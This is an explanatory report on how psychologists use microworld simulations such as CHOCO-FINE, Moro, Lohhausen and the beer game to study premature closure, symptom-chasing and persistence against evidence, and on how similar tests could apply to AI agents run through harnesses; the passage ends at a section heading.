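# Testing AI agents for premature closure and symptom-chasing in complex system management

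## What is a microworld, and which mistakes are at issue?

A microworld is a computer simulation of a complex system, such as a company, a town or a burning forest, that a participant manages over many rounds. Psychologists have used microworlds since the 1970s to study how people make decisions when effects are delayed and each decision affects the next. Researchers now give similar tasks to AI systems. The mistakes at issue are settling on an explanation too early, treating symptoms without fixing their cause, and sticking with a plan after results show it isn't working.

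### One month in a chocolate company

CHOCO-FINE is a microworld that the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed with business experts, in which the participant runs a chocolate company. The main screen shows the account balance, production, demand, sales, deliveries, stock and open orders. A production screen shows six machines, the kinds of chocolate each can make, and 20 working days split into halves. A marketing screen shows a city map with the size of the market in each district. The participant uses this screen to set prices, design products, buy advertising and hire sales representatives. Participants can see the company's own figures for free but must pay for information about customers and competitors.

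Suppose sales of one bar fell last month and unsold boxes are piling up. The participant can cut the price, switch the machine to another product, advertise, or pay for market research. Clicking "continue" ends the month, and the main screen then shows the new balance, sales and stock level, but not why they changed. If sales recover, the cause may be the price cut, the advertising, or something at a competitor that the participant never looked up.

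In *Comparing Business Experts and Novices in Complex Problem Solving* (Güss, Edelstein and colleagues, 2017), 25 small business owners, 49 business students and 66 psychology students each ran this company for about two hours. The company began with 2.1 million in its account. After 19 simulated months, only 9% of participants had more than that, and balances ranged from −5.8 million to +3.6 million.

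### The five features of a complex problem

Psychologists call this kind of work complex problem solving, which means reaching goals in a system that changes over time and has many linked, partly hidden variables. Dörner and Funke (2017) list five typical features in *Complex Problem Solving*. Schoppek and Fischer (2015), in *Complex problem solving*, call the list uncontroversial among researchers.

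CHOCO-FINE has all five. It contains more than 1,000 variables in 19 areas, so nobody can attend to everything. The variables are linked, so a price cut made to clear stock also changes income and the load on the machines. Much of the structure is hidden, including how strongly advertising affects demand. The company's situation changes over time through both the participant's decisions and events such as a competitor's new product. Goals also conflict, because advertising meant to win customers drains the account that Güss and colleagues used to score performance.

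Not all of these belong to the simulation. Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, points out that links and change over time are properties of the system, but the experimenter decides how much to disclose and which goals to set. Two laboratories can therefore run the same program and pose different problems. Dörner and Funke also want to reserve the label for tasks that no single routine can solve, so they exclude small linear puzzles such as those in the MicroDYN test, where varying one input at a time is enough.

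### Stocks, flows, delays and feedback

Much of the difficulty comes from stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like boxes in a warehouse, and flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. A delay is the time between an action and its effect. In a feedback loop, a change in one quantity affects others, which in turn affect the first.

A small example model for Vensim, a program that simulates such systems, describes a firm in which each worker makes one frame a month. Sales run at 100 frames a month until month 20, then jump to 150 and stay there. Each month the firm closes a third of the gap between the number of workers it has and the number it wants. Suppose it has 300 frames in stock when sales jump and hires only to match sales. In month 20 it makes 100 frames and sells 150, so the stock drops by 50. A month later it makes about 117 and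 the stock drops by another 33. The stock keeps falling even as production rises, because sales still exceed production. It levels off near 150 and doesn't recover, because the hiring rule doesn't take stock into account.

In the second version, the manager also watches the stock and aims each month to produce enough for sales plus half of the missing frames. The table shows both versions, calculated in monthly steps.

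| Month | Workers, hiring for sales only | Stock | Workers, hiring for sales and stock | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| 21 | 117 | 250 | 117 | 250 |
| 22 | 128 | 217 | 136 | 217 |
| 23 | 135 | 194 | 155 | 203 |
| 26 | 146 | 163 | 181 | 255 |
| 28 | 148 | 156 | 171 | 314 |
| 31 | 149 | 152 | 143 | 349 |

The new rule creates a loop from stock to hiring to production and back to stock. Because hiring lags, the firm keeps adding workers after it has enough. It reaches 181 workers when sales require 150, overfills the warehouse, and then its workforce shrinks below what it needs. Customer demand has not changed since month 20, so a manager who blames customers for the swing has misidentified the cause.

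### Large scenarios and small tasks

The field has two European origins. Dörner and his colleagues in Germany began their work in the mid-1970s because they were dissatisfied with how poorly intelligence tests predicted everyday problem solving. They built ever larger scenarios, up to the simulated town of Lohhausen, which had more than 2,000 variables. Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist who came to the subject from memory research, preferred very simple tasks that an experimenter could control tightly.

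The best known of these is the sugar factory, which Broadbent designed with Dianne Berry. The participant chooses a workforce each round and tries to hold production at 9,000 tons. Said, Engelhart and colleagues (2016), in *Applying Mathematical Optimization Methods to an ACT-R Instance-Based Learning Model*, give the hidden rule:

next production = 2 × workforce − current production + a random −1, 0 or +1

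Production is measured in thousands of tons. Workforce and production both stay between 1 and 12, and production from 8 to 10 counts as on target. Production starts at 6. Ignoring the random term, a participant who keeps the workforce at 9 gets 12, then 6, then 12 again. Production alternates under a constant workforce because the formula subtracts the previous round's production. Said and colleagues report that people control the factory better than chance but far from optimally, and that even successful participants often cannot describe how it works.

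Funke wanted small systems that researchers could compare with one another, and wrote them as equations. One has two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, Y and Z:

next Y = 2A

next Z = 3A − 2B + 0.5Y + 0.9Z

If every variable starts at zero and A is set to 1 for a single round, Z is 3 in the next round and 3.7 in the one after, because part of the effect travels through Y. Anyone who judges A by its immediate result therefore underestimates it. Large scenarios look more like the real world, but Funke objected that a finding from one may reflect the peculiarities of that program, and there is no easy way to check. When the equations are known, an experimenter can calculate the best move and what a participant could have inferred at each round.

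American researchers did parallel work under the name dynamic decision making. Dörner and Funke trace the term to Ward Edwards, who in 1962 described sequences of decisions made in an environment that changes because of those decisions, independently of them, or both.

### Telling the three mistakes apart

In the chocolate bar example, sales might be falling because a competitor has brought out a better bar. Market research would reveal this, but it costs money.

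Premature closure means accepting an explanation before the evidence separates it from its rivals, as when a participant decides that the bar is too expensive without checking anything else. The participant has skipped the discriminating experiment, a test whose outcome depends on which candidate cause is true. Symptom-chasing means acting on visible effects while leaving their cause in place, as when the participant holds a clearance sale every month and never changes the product. Persistence against evidence means keeping a belief or policy after results have contradicted it, such as cutting the price a fourth time after three cuts did not bring buyers back.

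| Mistake | What the log shows | What would excuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | The participant commits to one cause while another still fits the data, and passes over an affordable check | Checking cost more than a wrong guess would |
| Symptom-chasing | The same trouble returns after each repair, and the participant never acts on its source | The source was out of reach, or the damage could not wait |
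| Persistence against evidence | Results contradict the participant's forecast, and the belief or policy stays the same | The effect had not had time to appear, or chance could explain the result |

The mistakes often occur together, but they don't have to. A participant may know about the competitor and still keep discounting. Another may commit to a guess too early and happen to be right, which is still premature closure because the definition depends on the evidence available at the time of commitment. A log of actions can't always show whether a participant cut prices out of belief in the remedy or only to buy time, so an observer also needs some record of what the participant thought.

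Premature closure is a term from research on medical diagnosis. In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning* (1985), Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini asked physicians, residents and medical students to draw up complete problem lists from three case abstracts. Premature closure was frequent at every level of training, and raters agreed well on where it occurred. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of which involved a death, and found that premature closure was the most common cause and lack of knowledge an uncommon one.

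Medical usage is often wider than the definition above. Merck Manuals' *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* describes premature closure as "jumping to and holding on to a presumptive diagnosis", which combines closure with persistence. A case from AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, shows why it helps to separate the two. A patient left hospital with a provisional diagnosis of inflamed blood vessels in the central nervous system. Closure occurred over the following months, as the clinicians came to treat the diagnosis as certain, both in the notes and in their own minds. Persistence followed when they failed to revisit the diagnosis after contradictory data came in, and continued the wrong treatment.

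An early guess is not in itself a mistake. Sprafka (1973), in *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, found that the timing of people's first hypothesis made little difference to medical problem solving.

### When the same behaviour is reasonable

Gathering more information before acting is sometimes not worthwhile. Suppose a fault has two possible causes, and the likelier one has a probability of 90%. A test that identifies the cause costs $10, and repairing the wrong part costs $50. Skipping the test and repairing the likelier part loses 0.1 × $50 = $5 on average, so acting at once is the better choice. If the wrong repair costs $200, the expected loss is $20 and the participant should test first. The log of actions could be identical in both cases, so the log alone can't show whether skipping the test was a mistake.

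The chocolate company is a less clear example. In the first three months, the business owners spent less on market research than either group of students, yet they lost the least money overall. They were still careful, spending about 28 minutes on the first two months, compared with 20 for business students and 18 for psychology students, and much of the information they could read in that time was free. Güss and colleagues still suspect that the general neglect of market research is one reason most participants lost money.

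Whether a behavior is a mistake also depends on timing. *Oh no, the forest is burning!* (Smith, Hermida and Güss, 2022) uses two microworlds with opposite demands. In WinFire, the participant commands fire trucks and helicopters while 15 fires break out at programmed times within 11 minutes. No command can stop a fire from starting, so the participant has to rush from one fire to the next, even though this looks like symptom-chasing. In Coldstore, the participant turns a control wheel to bring a cold-storage room to 4°C, and the temperature responds late. Quick corrections do harm there, and it may be right to leave the wheel alone while the thermometer still shows the wrong value. The frame-making firm also responds late. Under the rule that rebuilds the stock, the stock keeps falling for three months before it starts to rise, so a manager who gave up in month 22 would have abandoned a policy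 that was about to work.

A recent dispute shows how hard it is to prove premature closure even in a controlled experiment. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had 58 medical students diagnose 12 written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading detail. Mean accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 when it came at the end and 0.11 when it came at the start. Only the early detail made students read faster, at 0.44 seconds a word instead of 0.49, which the researchers interpret as a direct observation of premature closure. They concede that students who were only looking for confirmation might show the same pattern, and that the instruction to work quickly may have enlarged the effect.

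Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, objects that the misleading detail is clinical evidence to the student, so even a flawless calculator of probabilities would shift towards the wrong diagnosis on seeing it. The objection is strong against the drop in accuracy but weaker against the reading times, because such a calculator would respond the same way whether the detail came first or last. Norman adds that reviewers have failed to agree on which biases are present in a given case. Voytovich and colleagues did find agreement, but their raters were looking for one narrow thing in three fixed cases. A test of premature closure therefore has to specify beforehand which explanations the evidence allows at each round and what resources a check uses. A test of persistence must also state how long an effect takes to show.

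### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

The AI systems at issue are language models, which take in a text and return a continuation. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes each call to the model as drawing one possible completion of the prompt. A model cannot click "continue" without a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. Some papers call this a scaffold.

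An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools and sees the results. For a game like CHOCO-FINE, the harness would write the month's figures and the permitted commands into a prompt. The model might answer with a few sentences of reasoning and a command to lower a price. The harness would then run the command in the simulation, add the new figures to the text and call the model again.

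An agent's trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, actions and observations in one run. The nearest human counterpart is a decision log together with a recording of the participant thinking aloud. Smith and colleagues collected such recordings and sorted 12,542 statements from WinFire alone into categories such as identifying a problem, gathering information and planning. Agreement between coders ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An agent's run produces a written record automatically, but the harness can make that record harder to interpret. If the harness drops old months from the prompt to save space, an agent may repeat a failed price cut because it no longer has the figures that showed the failure. In the decision log, this looks the same as persistence against evidence.

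## How did people fail in simulated towns, countries and factories?

Much of what psychologists know about these mistakes comes from a small family of simulations that Dörner and his colleagues built. In *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, a lecture on thinking and acting under uncertainty, Dörner (1983) explained why his group had people play games. Politicians and managers are hard to study because they dislike being observed and their biographies are often incomplete or false. Letters to newspapers mostly come from readers who think they could run things better themselves, so the researchers let people try it in simulations.

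### A country, a town, a tribe and a shirt factory

One of the earliest simulations was Tanaland, a fictional developing country that Dörner and Reither described in 1978. Participants typically improved food supplies and medical care, but the population then grew faster than the harvest, and famine followed.

*Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* (Buchner, 1995) describes the procedure for Lohhausen, a simulation in which each participant was mayor of a small town for ten simulated years. Participants had eight two-hour sessions and one vague instruction, to make sure that the town prospered. An experimenter operated the computer for them, answering their questions and entering their decisions. At the start they heard about problems that differed greatly in importance: many young people had no work, the swimming pool needed new tiles, and transport links to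 the surrounding area were poor. Dörner's group tracked the town's capital, production, unemployment, housing shortage and resident satisfaction over the 120 simulated months.

Moro has far fewer variables, but the links between them are hard to discover. *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) describes the simulated tribe as about 500 semi-nomads who live on millet and cattle at the southern edge of the Sahel. The participant is an aid worker with 20 simulated years and a loan to spend on things like wells, fertilizer, cattle or a field hospital. The program can carry out 25 actions, but participants have to think of them without a list. If someone proposes an action the program can't handle, such as tourism, the experimenter gives a plausible reason for refusing. Disasters build up slowly, as wells draw down the groundwater or a growing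 herd eats the pasture past the point of recovery.

Tailorshop is a simulated shirt factory that the player runs for twelve simulated months. Players buy raw material, hire and dismiss workers, and set wages, shirt prices, and spending on advertising and machine maintenance. The system is small, but its goals conflict because the player has to raise both revenue and wages. Players are usually scored on the factory's capital at the end, though psychologists disagree about what that score measures.

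In the cold store task, the automatic control of a supermarket's storage room has broken, and the participant must regulate the temperature by hand with a wheel. Smith and colleagues describe a wheel that runs from 0 to 200, a game that lasts 100 cycles of eight seconds, and a score that is the sum of all deviations from the target temperature. The numbers on the wheel are not degrees, so the participant has to work out what each position does from delayed readings.

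| Simulation | Role | Variables | Length of a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohhausen | Mayor | More than 2,000 | 10 years, in eight two-hour sessions |
| CHOCO-FINE | Head of a chocolate company | More than 1,000 | 12 to 24 months, in 1 to 2 hours |
| Moro | Aid worker | 65 | 20 years, in 1 to 2 hours |
| WinFire | Fire commander | 30 | 11 to 15 minutes |
| Tailorshop | Factory manager | 24 | 12 months |
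| Cold store | Supermarket manager | A few | 13 minutes |

### What the participants did

Dörner and Güss list 24 errors and illustrate each with one episode. They drew on 75 German and Austrian managers who played Moro or CHOCO-FINE in groups, 535 students from five countries who played WinFire, and 114 German and American students who played Moro.

Some participants acted before they had explored. One Moro team read in the instructions that water was short and that tsetse flies, which endanger the cattle, had multiplied. Without discussing goals, the team drilled deep wells and hired a company to spray insecticide. The herd grew, ate all the grass and permanently destroyed the vegetation. This looks like symptom-chasing, because the team responded to two complaints and ignored the pasture the herd depended on. It would also be premature closure if the players believed that water and flies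 were the only things holding the tribe back, but they skipped the discussion that would have shown whether they did.

Dörner describes people as working on the "repair service principle" when they take up the most conspicuous trouble and drop it as soon as a more conspicuous one appears. Schaub, in *Störungen und Fehler beim Denken und Problemlösen*, a survey of errors in thinking and problem solving, adds that removing one trouble often creates the next, because people who work this way don't notice that their goals conflict. A CHOCO-FINE player reasoned, "We did not sell anything; therefore we need to reduce our production." This is symptom-chasing, because cutting production stops unsold boxes from piling up but doesn't address whatever stopped people from buying.

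Other teams overlooked side effects. One Moro team reasoned that the tribe slaughters 150 cattle a year and that a herd grows by 25% a year, so 1,000 cattle would be more than enough because they would produce 250 calves. The team sold the rest and at first made good money. But a herd of young animals doesn't grow at all at first, and at 150 slaughtered a year, 1,000 cattle with no calves would be gone in under seven years. Sleeping sickness killed more of them, and the number of people to feed was rising. The herd collapsed, and the team had to buy cattle to get back to the roughly 2,800 it needed. The error is closest to premature closure, because the team accepted a calculation based on a single growth rate without asking how old the animals were.

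Jumping between topics, or "thematic vagabonding", is a related habit. Schaub describes people who drop a task when it proves harder than expected and pick another that looks manageable, so they start many tasks and finish none. A diagram in Dörner's lecture shows an hour's work by two participants. One stays with a subject, goes into detail and returns to the main question, while the other changes subject every few minutes. Jumping easily leads to symptom-chasing, because finding a cause usually takes longer than patching its effects, but it is not itself one of the three mistakes.

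The opposite habit is to retreat into one small topic. A WinFire player announced, "I will deal with this one fire first," sent trucks and helicopters to it, and cut down the trees around it. Meanwhile two other fires spread towards the cities, and one grew too large for the brigade to control. Rushing from fire to fire is the right policy in this game, so the player's mistake was to stay with one. People can also retreat into research. Some groups had three hours for Moro and spent 90 minutes gathering information before their first decision. An observer who looked only for premature closure would find no fault with these groups.

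Dörner and Güss call it "ballistic action" when people give an order and never check the result, because nobody can steer a cannonball after firing it. One Moro team paid nutrition specialists to change the tribe's eating habits. The campaign worked, and the Moros ate less beef, so the team could have sold more cattle. The team never found out because it had moved on to other problems. Unlike someone who persists against evidence, a player who acts ballistically never sees the contradicting result, so telling the two apart requires a record of what the player looked up.

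Checking results doesn't help a player who misreads them. Another Moro team sprayed against tsetse flies for a year and saw the count go from about 30,000 to 30,500. The players concluded that the spraying was useless and stopped. The fly population then rose, with catastrophic effects on the cattle, because the spraying had been holding it steady. The team had compared the count with the previous year's, when it needed to estimate what the count would have been without insecticide. It would have been right to keep spraying, even if that might have looked stubborn given the flat figures.

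The last habit is explaining failures away. A CHOCO-FINE team found that its nut chocolate had sold poorly despite being in demand and in production. The players decided that dealers must have had better offers from another company, but the production table showed that the factory had made the nut chocolate only in the second half of the month. This is an almost pure case of premature closure, since a free check of the table would have separated the two explanations. Another team advertised its chocolate as modern, then commissioned market research and learned that customers didn't care about modernity, but left the advertising unchanged. This persistence against evidence resembles what researchers on investment decisions call escalation of commitment. Dörner also reports uglier cases, in which players responded to falling factory output with mass dismissals or threatened to execute workers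 for "sabotage".

### Stories and counts

The 24 episodes show that intelligent adults make these errors, but not how often they make them or how much of a bad result each error explains. Dörner and Güss compare themselves to ethnographers who observe and list what they see, and they state that they did not establish which errors are more frequent, in which situations or among which people. A sceptic may also suspect that the researchers picked these episodes because they make good reading.

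The list can also encourage hindsight bias. It includes deciding too early and too late, and planning too little and too much, so an observer who knows that a game went badly can nearly always find an entry that fits. Schaub also concedes that every one of these behaviours is promising in some situation.

A reader of Dörner's book makes a different complaint in *notes on the logic of failure* (2016), that the experimenters seem to have had much room to influence which behaviours succeeded in the simulated towns and countries. This is partly right for Lohhausen and Moro. A program calculated the consequences, so the experimenter couldn't decide that a well would dry up, but the experimenter did decide how to answer questions and what to refuse. Buchner suspects that this affected the link found in Lohhausen between self-confidence and success, because a confident person finds it easier to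 question an experimenter.

Other findings do rest on counts. In the Lohhausen work, Dörner's group taped the sessions and tallied questions, decisions and changes of topic. But some of the field's count-based findings have not been replicated. Roth found that people who often used words such as "all", "always" and "must" controlled their systems poorly, but Roth and colleagues later failed to repeat the result.

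Buchner describes an experiment by Beckmann that gives better evidence for premature closure. All participants worked with the same set of equations, but some saw an abstract machine with three dials and three gauges, while others saw a cherry tree, with water, light and warmth as inputs and cherries, leaves and insects as outputs. Those who saw the machine learned how it worked, while those who saw the tree learned nothing, presumably because they kept to what they already believed about trees. Since only the labels differed, neither the difficulty of the equations nor the experimenter's choice of anecdotes can explain the difference in learning.

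### What separated good mayors from bad ones

Dörner's lecture compares the best Lohhausen participants with the worst, which shows the range clearly but makes the typical difference look larger than it is.

The successful mayors first worked out what "prosper" should mean. Dörner measured how consistent participants' priorities were by correlating the areas in which they made decisions in one session with those in the next. The correlation was fairly high for good participants, who shifted their priorities only moderately, and low for bad ones, who kept changing them. It measures repair service behaviour only indirectly, because a mayor whose priorities shifted for sound reasons would also score low.

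Both groups asked questions in the same way at the beginning. As the game went on, the successful mayors asked fewer but more detailed questions. They also tended to repeat the answers in their own words, more than the unsuccessful mayors did. When told that the number of apprentices without a place was 353, a successful mayor would say something like "So 353 school-leavers have no training place."

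Good participants made more decisions than bad ones, both overall and for each aim. They combined a main measure with several supporting ones and tended to announce their decisions together at the end of a session, while bad participants scattered isolated decisions throughout. Bad participants were also significantly more prone to aggression and to flight. Some developed headaches, forgot appointments or overslept. Others debated the purpose of the experiment with the experimenter when they should have been thinking about the town.

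Dörner reported that intelligence, education and a background in science or the humanities made no difference to success, although later studies of intelligence had much more mixed results. Self-confidence did correlate with success, but Dörner's group assessed it after the game. Funke later showed that such correlations are much larger when people fill in the questionnaire after the game rather than before, so some of the confidence probably came from having done well.

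An experiment by Hesse, Spies and Lüer provides stronger evidence that motivation matters. They had people fight an epidemic in a simulated small town, telling one group that it was smallpox and the other that it was influenza, though the underlying system was identical. The smallpox group felt more involved, took more time and controlled the disease better.

### Dörner's explanation

Dörner starts from a limit on capacity. People store a great deal in long-term memory but can take in and process only a little new information at a time, and they can act on only one intention at once. In his model, each intention competes for control through a "selection pressure":

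pressure = the smaller of w / (1 + e^(−a(t − T))) and w / (1 + e^(−b(T − t)))

Here w is the importance of the job, t is the present time and T is the deadline. The values a and b depend on how effective the person expects to be. The pressure rises as the deadline approaches and falls once it has passed.

Suppose a and b are both 1, and a mayor has two jobs. Housing has an importance of 10 and is due in month 12. The swimming pool has an importance of 6 and is due in month 8. In month 8 the pressure is 3.0 for the pool and 0.2 for housing, so the mayor works on the pool even though housing matters more. By month 10 the pressure has fallen to 0.7 for the pool and risen to 1.2 for housing, so the mayor switches. Nobody in this example has set a priority, and the mayor works on whichever job is more urgent at the time.

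When work goes badly, the person's estimate of their own effectiveness drops, and so does the pressure behind the current job, so they may switch to another. Dörner reports that changing only these estimates made the model go from working in an orderly sequence to jumping between jobs or getting stuck in unimportant details. The output looked like human behaviour, but he said it was still an open question whether the model could predict what a real person would do next.

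Repeated failure leads to helplessness. People then plan as little as possible, take the first option that looks usable and fall back on what they have done before. They also stop revising their beliefs when experience contradicts them. Dörner calls this an emergency reaction and suspects that it is a relic from a time when people faced predators and quick, habitual responses were safest. On this account, losing control makes people persist against the evidence, so players who are coping well should do this less.

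He thought analogies protected people from helplessness. Somebody who has never seen a refrigerator factory can start by thinking about how to roll a cigarette, which also involves raw material, steps and a product. The unsuccessful participants complained that nothing occurred to them. But analogies can also mislead. One CHOCO-FINE team copied the milk chocolate of a successful competitor whose customers were mostly young professionals. CHOCO-FINE had no special standing with those customers, its own customers disliked the new bar, and sales fell.

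Forgetting also contributes to failure. Schaub points out that people tend to lose track of a decision once they have passed it on. News of its effects arrives late, if at all, and by then they may no longer connect it with anything they did.

By 2022 Dörner and Güss had moved the emphasis from limited capacity to motives, arguing that people make these errors mainly to protect their feeling of competence. In their theory, a person who feels incompetent becomes aroused, thinks more coarsely, and looks for any activity that makes them feel competent again, such as filling in tables of chocolate sales or making a bold decision. Ignoring market research also helps, because it spares the team from admitting a mistake. These errors bring immediate relief while the problem gets worse.

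The theory fits the episodes, but Dörner and Güss inferred the motives from the same behaviour that the motives are supposed to explain. They use the wish to feel competent to explain both the team that wanted to drop milk chocolate after a slight dip in sales and the players who kept putting decisions off. A theory that can explain opposite errors with the same motive is hard to refute. Funke similarly found an earlier version too weak to yield testable predictions. Researchers could check only one prediction, that people who are confident in their ability to handle new situations should perform better. Buchner reports that this held in Moro but failed in a simple cold store task.

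What to expect from AI agents depends on which part of the explanation is right. If people err mainly to protect a feeling of competence, there is no obvious reason for a system without that feeling to err in the same way. Limited capacity and forgetting could more easily affect AI agents, because a harness can impose both.

### Business owners, students and four countries

Güss and colleagues compared business owners with students in CHOCO-FINE to test whether experts are more rigid than novices, because they rely on old solutions, or more flexible, because they know more alternatives. They counted how often each participant changed spending on advertising, staff and market research from one month to the next. Ten changes in 19 months gave a score of 0.53. The business owners made the most changes to staff and advertising, and people who adapted more did better.

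This is compatible with the Lohhausen result, where the good participants were the steady ones, because the two studies measured different things. The Lohhausen figure measures whether people kept working on the same areas, and the CHOCO-FINE figure measures whether they adjusted what they did within an area. A manager can do both, by keeping advertising as a priority and changing the campaign every month. Neither figure measures whether a particular change was a sensible response to the evidence, so a player who kept changing the advertising budget to chase symptoms would also count as flexible.

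The owners' advantage was also fragile. The difference between the three groups, averaged over the 19 months, only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). When Güss and colleagues compared the groups' curves over time, they found no significant difference in starting level or slope.

Older comparisons of experts and novices are no more consistent. Reither compared aid professionals with six to eight years of experence with postgraduates about to start the same career, in a simulated region of West Africa. The beginners were more likely to think in single chains of cause and effect and to ignore side effects. Putz-Osterloh had seven economics academics and 30 students play Tailorshop and then Moro. The academics learned more about both systems and described better strategies, but they ran the Tailorshop factory better than the Moro tribe. In a repeat with 24 business graduates and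 28 students from other fields, the business group ran both systems better, but the groups did not differ in strategic knowledge. Buchner judges that little can be learned so far from these few studies about what experts know that novices don't.

Smith and colleagues compared countries by recording students from Brazil, Germany, the Philippines and the United States thinking aloud, and examining what they said directly after noticing a problem. They predicted that Brazilians would talk about their feelings and themselves, Germans would plan, Filipinos would look for more information and Americans would state solutions. These predictions were only partly correct in the cold store, the less transparent of the two tasks, and the predicted pattern did not appear in WinFire. The samples were large, with 247 cold store recordings and more than 15,000 coded statements, but the participants in each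 country came from just two universities, and 70% were psychology majors.

Dörner and Funke cite an earlier comparison that is more relevant to premature closure. Brazilians tended to accept a problem as the instructions described it and were optimistic about their efforts, while Germans asked more about the background and were less optimistic. A habit of questioning the description should keep people from settling too early on someone else's explanation, but it can also lead to long delays, like those of the Moro groups that spent 90 minutes on research before acting.

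### Teaching people to do better

The Lohhausen study was also an experiment in training. Dörner's group trained participants in different ways, including teaching them strategy, to see whether it would make them better mayors. The results were disappointing, and they attracted so much less attention than the finding on intelligence that many later readers didn't notice that the study was an experiment.

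Putz-Osterloh then tried to teach self-reflection, which the good Lohhausen mayors had shown more often than the bad ones. In her first study, people running Tailorshop made decisions and then answered questions about what they had done and how they could improve. The questions had no effect on their results. She suspected they had been too general, so in a second study participants practised more specific ones, such as "Do I have a precise goal?" and "Do I have enough information?", on a training problem before they played Moro. They did no better than people without the practice, either at running the system or at describing how it worked.

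These failures cast doubt on reading the Lohhausen comparison as evidence that reflection made people successful. If it did, prompting people to reflect should have helped at least a little. People may instead have time to reflect when the town is doing well. Or asking the right question may be of little use to a player who doesn't know enough about the system to answer it.

Dörner and Funke describe another training experiment in which participants learned more about a system but were no better at applying what they had learned. They conclude that no strategy works across many different problems, and that performance improves only with specific feedback.

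## Do AI agents handle delays and accumulations better than people?

The beer game lets researchers test people and AI agents with the same delays and rules. In a comparison published in 2026, newer AI agents ran the game's supply chain at a lower cost than the average student team. This result doesn't show whether the agents keep track of goods they have ordered but not yet received, which people tend not to do.

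### How the beer game works

Four players form a supply chain for beer: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Management teachers have used the game since the 1960s. Each week every player goes through the same steps:

1. The player takes in the beer that the supplier shipped two weeks earlier.
2. An order arrives from the next player down the chain or, in the retailer's case, from customers.
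3. The player ships what the order asks for. If there is too little beer, the player owes the rest and ships it later.
4. The player pays $0.50 for each case in stock and $1.00 for each case owed.
5. The player orders more beer from the supplier, who receives the order a week later. The factory orders from its own production line.

The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The team tries to keep its total cost low. In the standard version, customers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Nothing else disturbs the system, yet orders to the factory usually surge and then collapse. The swings in orders grow from one stage to the next, which researchers call the bullwhip effect.

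### Sterman's ordering rule

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, proposed a rule for how people decide what to order. Players want to replace what customers take, bring their stock to a desired level, and keep enough beer on the way. In symbols:

O = max(0, L + a(S′ − S − b·SL))

- O is the number of cases the player orders this week. It can't be negative.
- L is the demand the player expects.
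- S is the player's stock, which is negative when the player owes beer.
- SL is the supply line, meaning all the cases ordered but not yet received.
- S′ is the target, which is the stock the player wants plus b times the supply line the player wants.
- a is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week.
- b is the weight the player gives to the supply line. At b = 1, a case on order counts as much as a case in stock. At b = 0, it doesn't count at all.

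The right size for the supply line depends on the delivery delay. In Sterman's example, a retailer who wants 1,000 widgets a week from a supplier who takes six weeks to deliver must have 6,000 on order.

Ignoring the supply line does no harm when actions take effect immediately. Someone hammering a nail can check it after each blow and hit it again if it still sticks out. But a diner who followed the same rule would keep ordering more dinners while waiting for the first, because they were still hungry.

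In the 1989 journal version, the average estimate of b was 0.34, so a typical player treated three cases on order as about one case in stock. Teams' costs averaged about $2,000 over 36 weeks, compared with about $200 for the benchmark, which used the same rule with the best settings. Most players showed premature closure by blaming outside events for swings that their own orders had produced. The retailers could have checked this explanation against their own sales, while the other three players on each team had no sales records and settled on it anyway.

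### One retailer, with and without the supply line

Suppose a retailer's supplier always delivers in full after four weeks. Each week customers take their beer, the retailer places an order, and then the beer ordered four weeks earlier arrives. Demand has been four cases a week for a long time, so the retailer has 12 cases left after serving customers and 16 on order. In week 1 demand rises to eight and stays there, and the retailer expects eight from then on. In this example, a is 0.5 and the target S′ is 12 + b × 4 × expected demand.

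In week 1 the stock is 12 + 4 − 8 = 8. With b = 1, the target is 12 + 4 × 8 = 44 and the order is 8 + 0.5 × (44 − 8 − 16) = 18. With b = 0, the target is 12 and the order is 8 + 0.5 × (12 − 8) = 10. Repeating the calculation each week gives these results:

| Week | Stock, b = 1 | Order, b = 1 | Stock, b = 0 | Order, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 | 14 |
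| 5 | −8 | 8.6 | −8 | 18 |
| 6 | 2 | 8.3 | −6 | 17 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 8.0 | 22 | 3 |
| 12 | 11.8 | 8.0 | 38 | 0 |
| 14 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 42 | 0 |
| 16 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 29 | 0 |
| 18 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 13 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 8.0 | −3 | 15.5 |

Up to week 5 the stock is the same in both cases, because nothing ordered after the rise has arrived. The retailer who counts the supply line orders less each week because the missing beer is already on its way, while the one who ignores it orders more each week because the shelf is emptier. The second retailer is symptom-chasing, because they keep responding to a shortage that earlier orders will fill.

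By week 9 the second retailer's stock is back at 12, but 62 cases are on the way, nearly twice the 32 the retailer needs. The stock climbs to 42, the retailer orders nothing for six weeks, and the shelf is empty again by week 20. By week 23 the retailer owes 16 cases, twice as many as in the first shortage.

At the game's prices, the first retailer has paid about $33 by week 9 and the second $34. By week 20 the totals are $98 and $177, so a short game would have shown little difference between them. The largest order doesn't distinguish them either. It is 18 for both, because even a retailer who counts every case must order extra once to fill a longer supply line.

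A surge in orders can therefore be reasonable when demand rises. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, ruled out this explanation by telling all players how demand was distributed and removing the other usual business reasons for a bullwhip effect, but the players still produced one.

### Reading a stock from its flows

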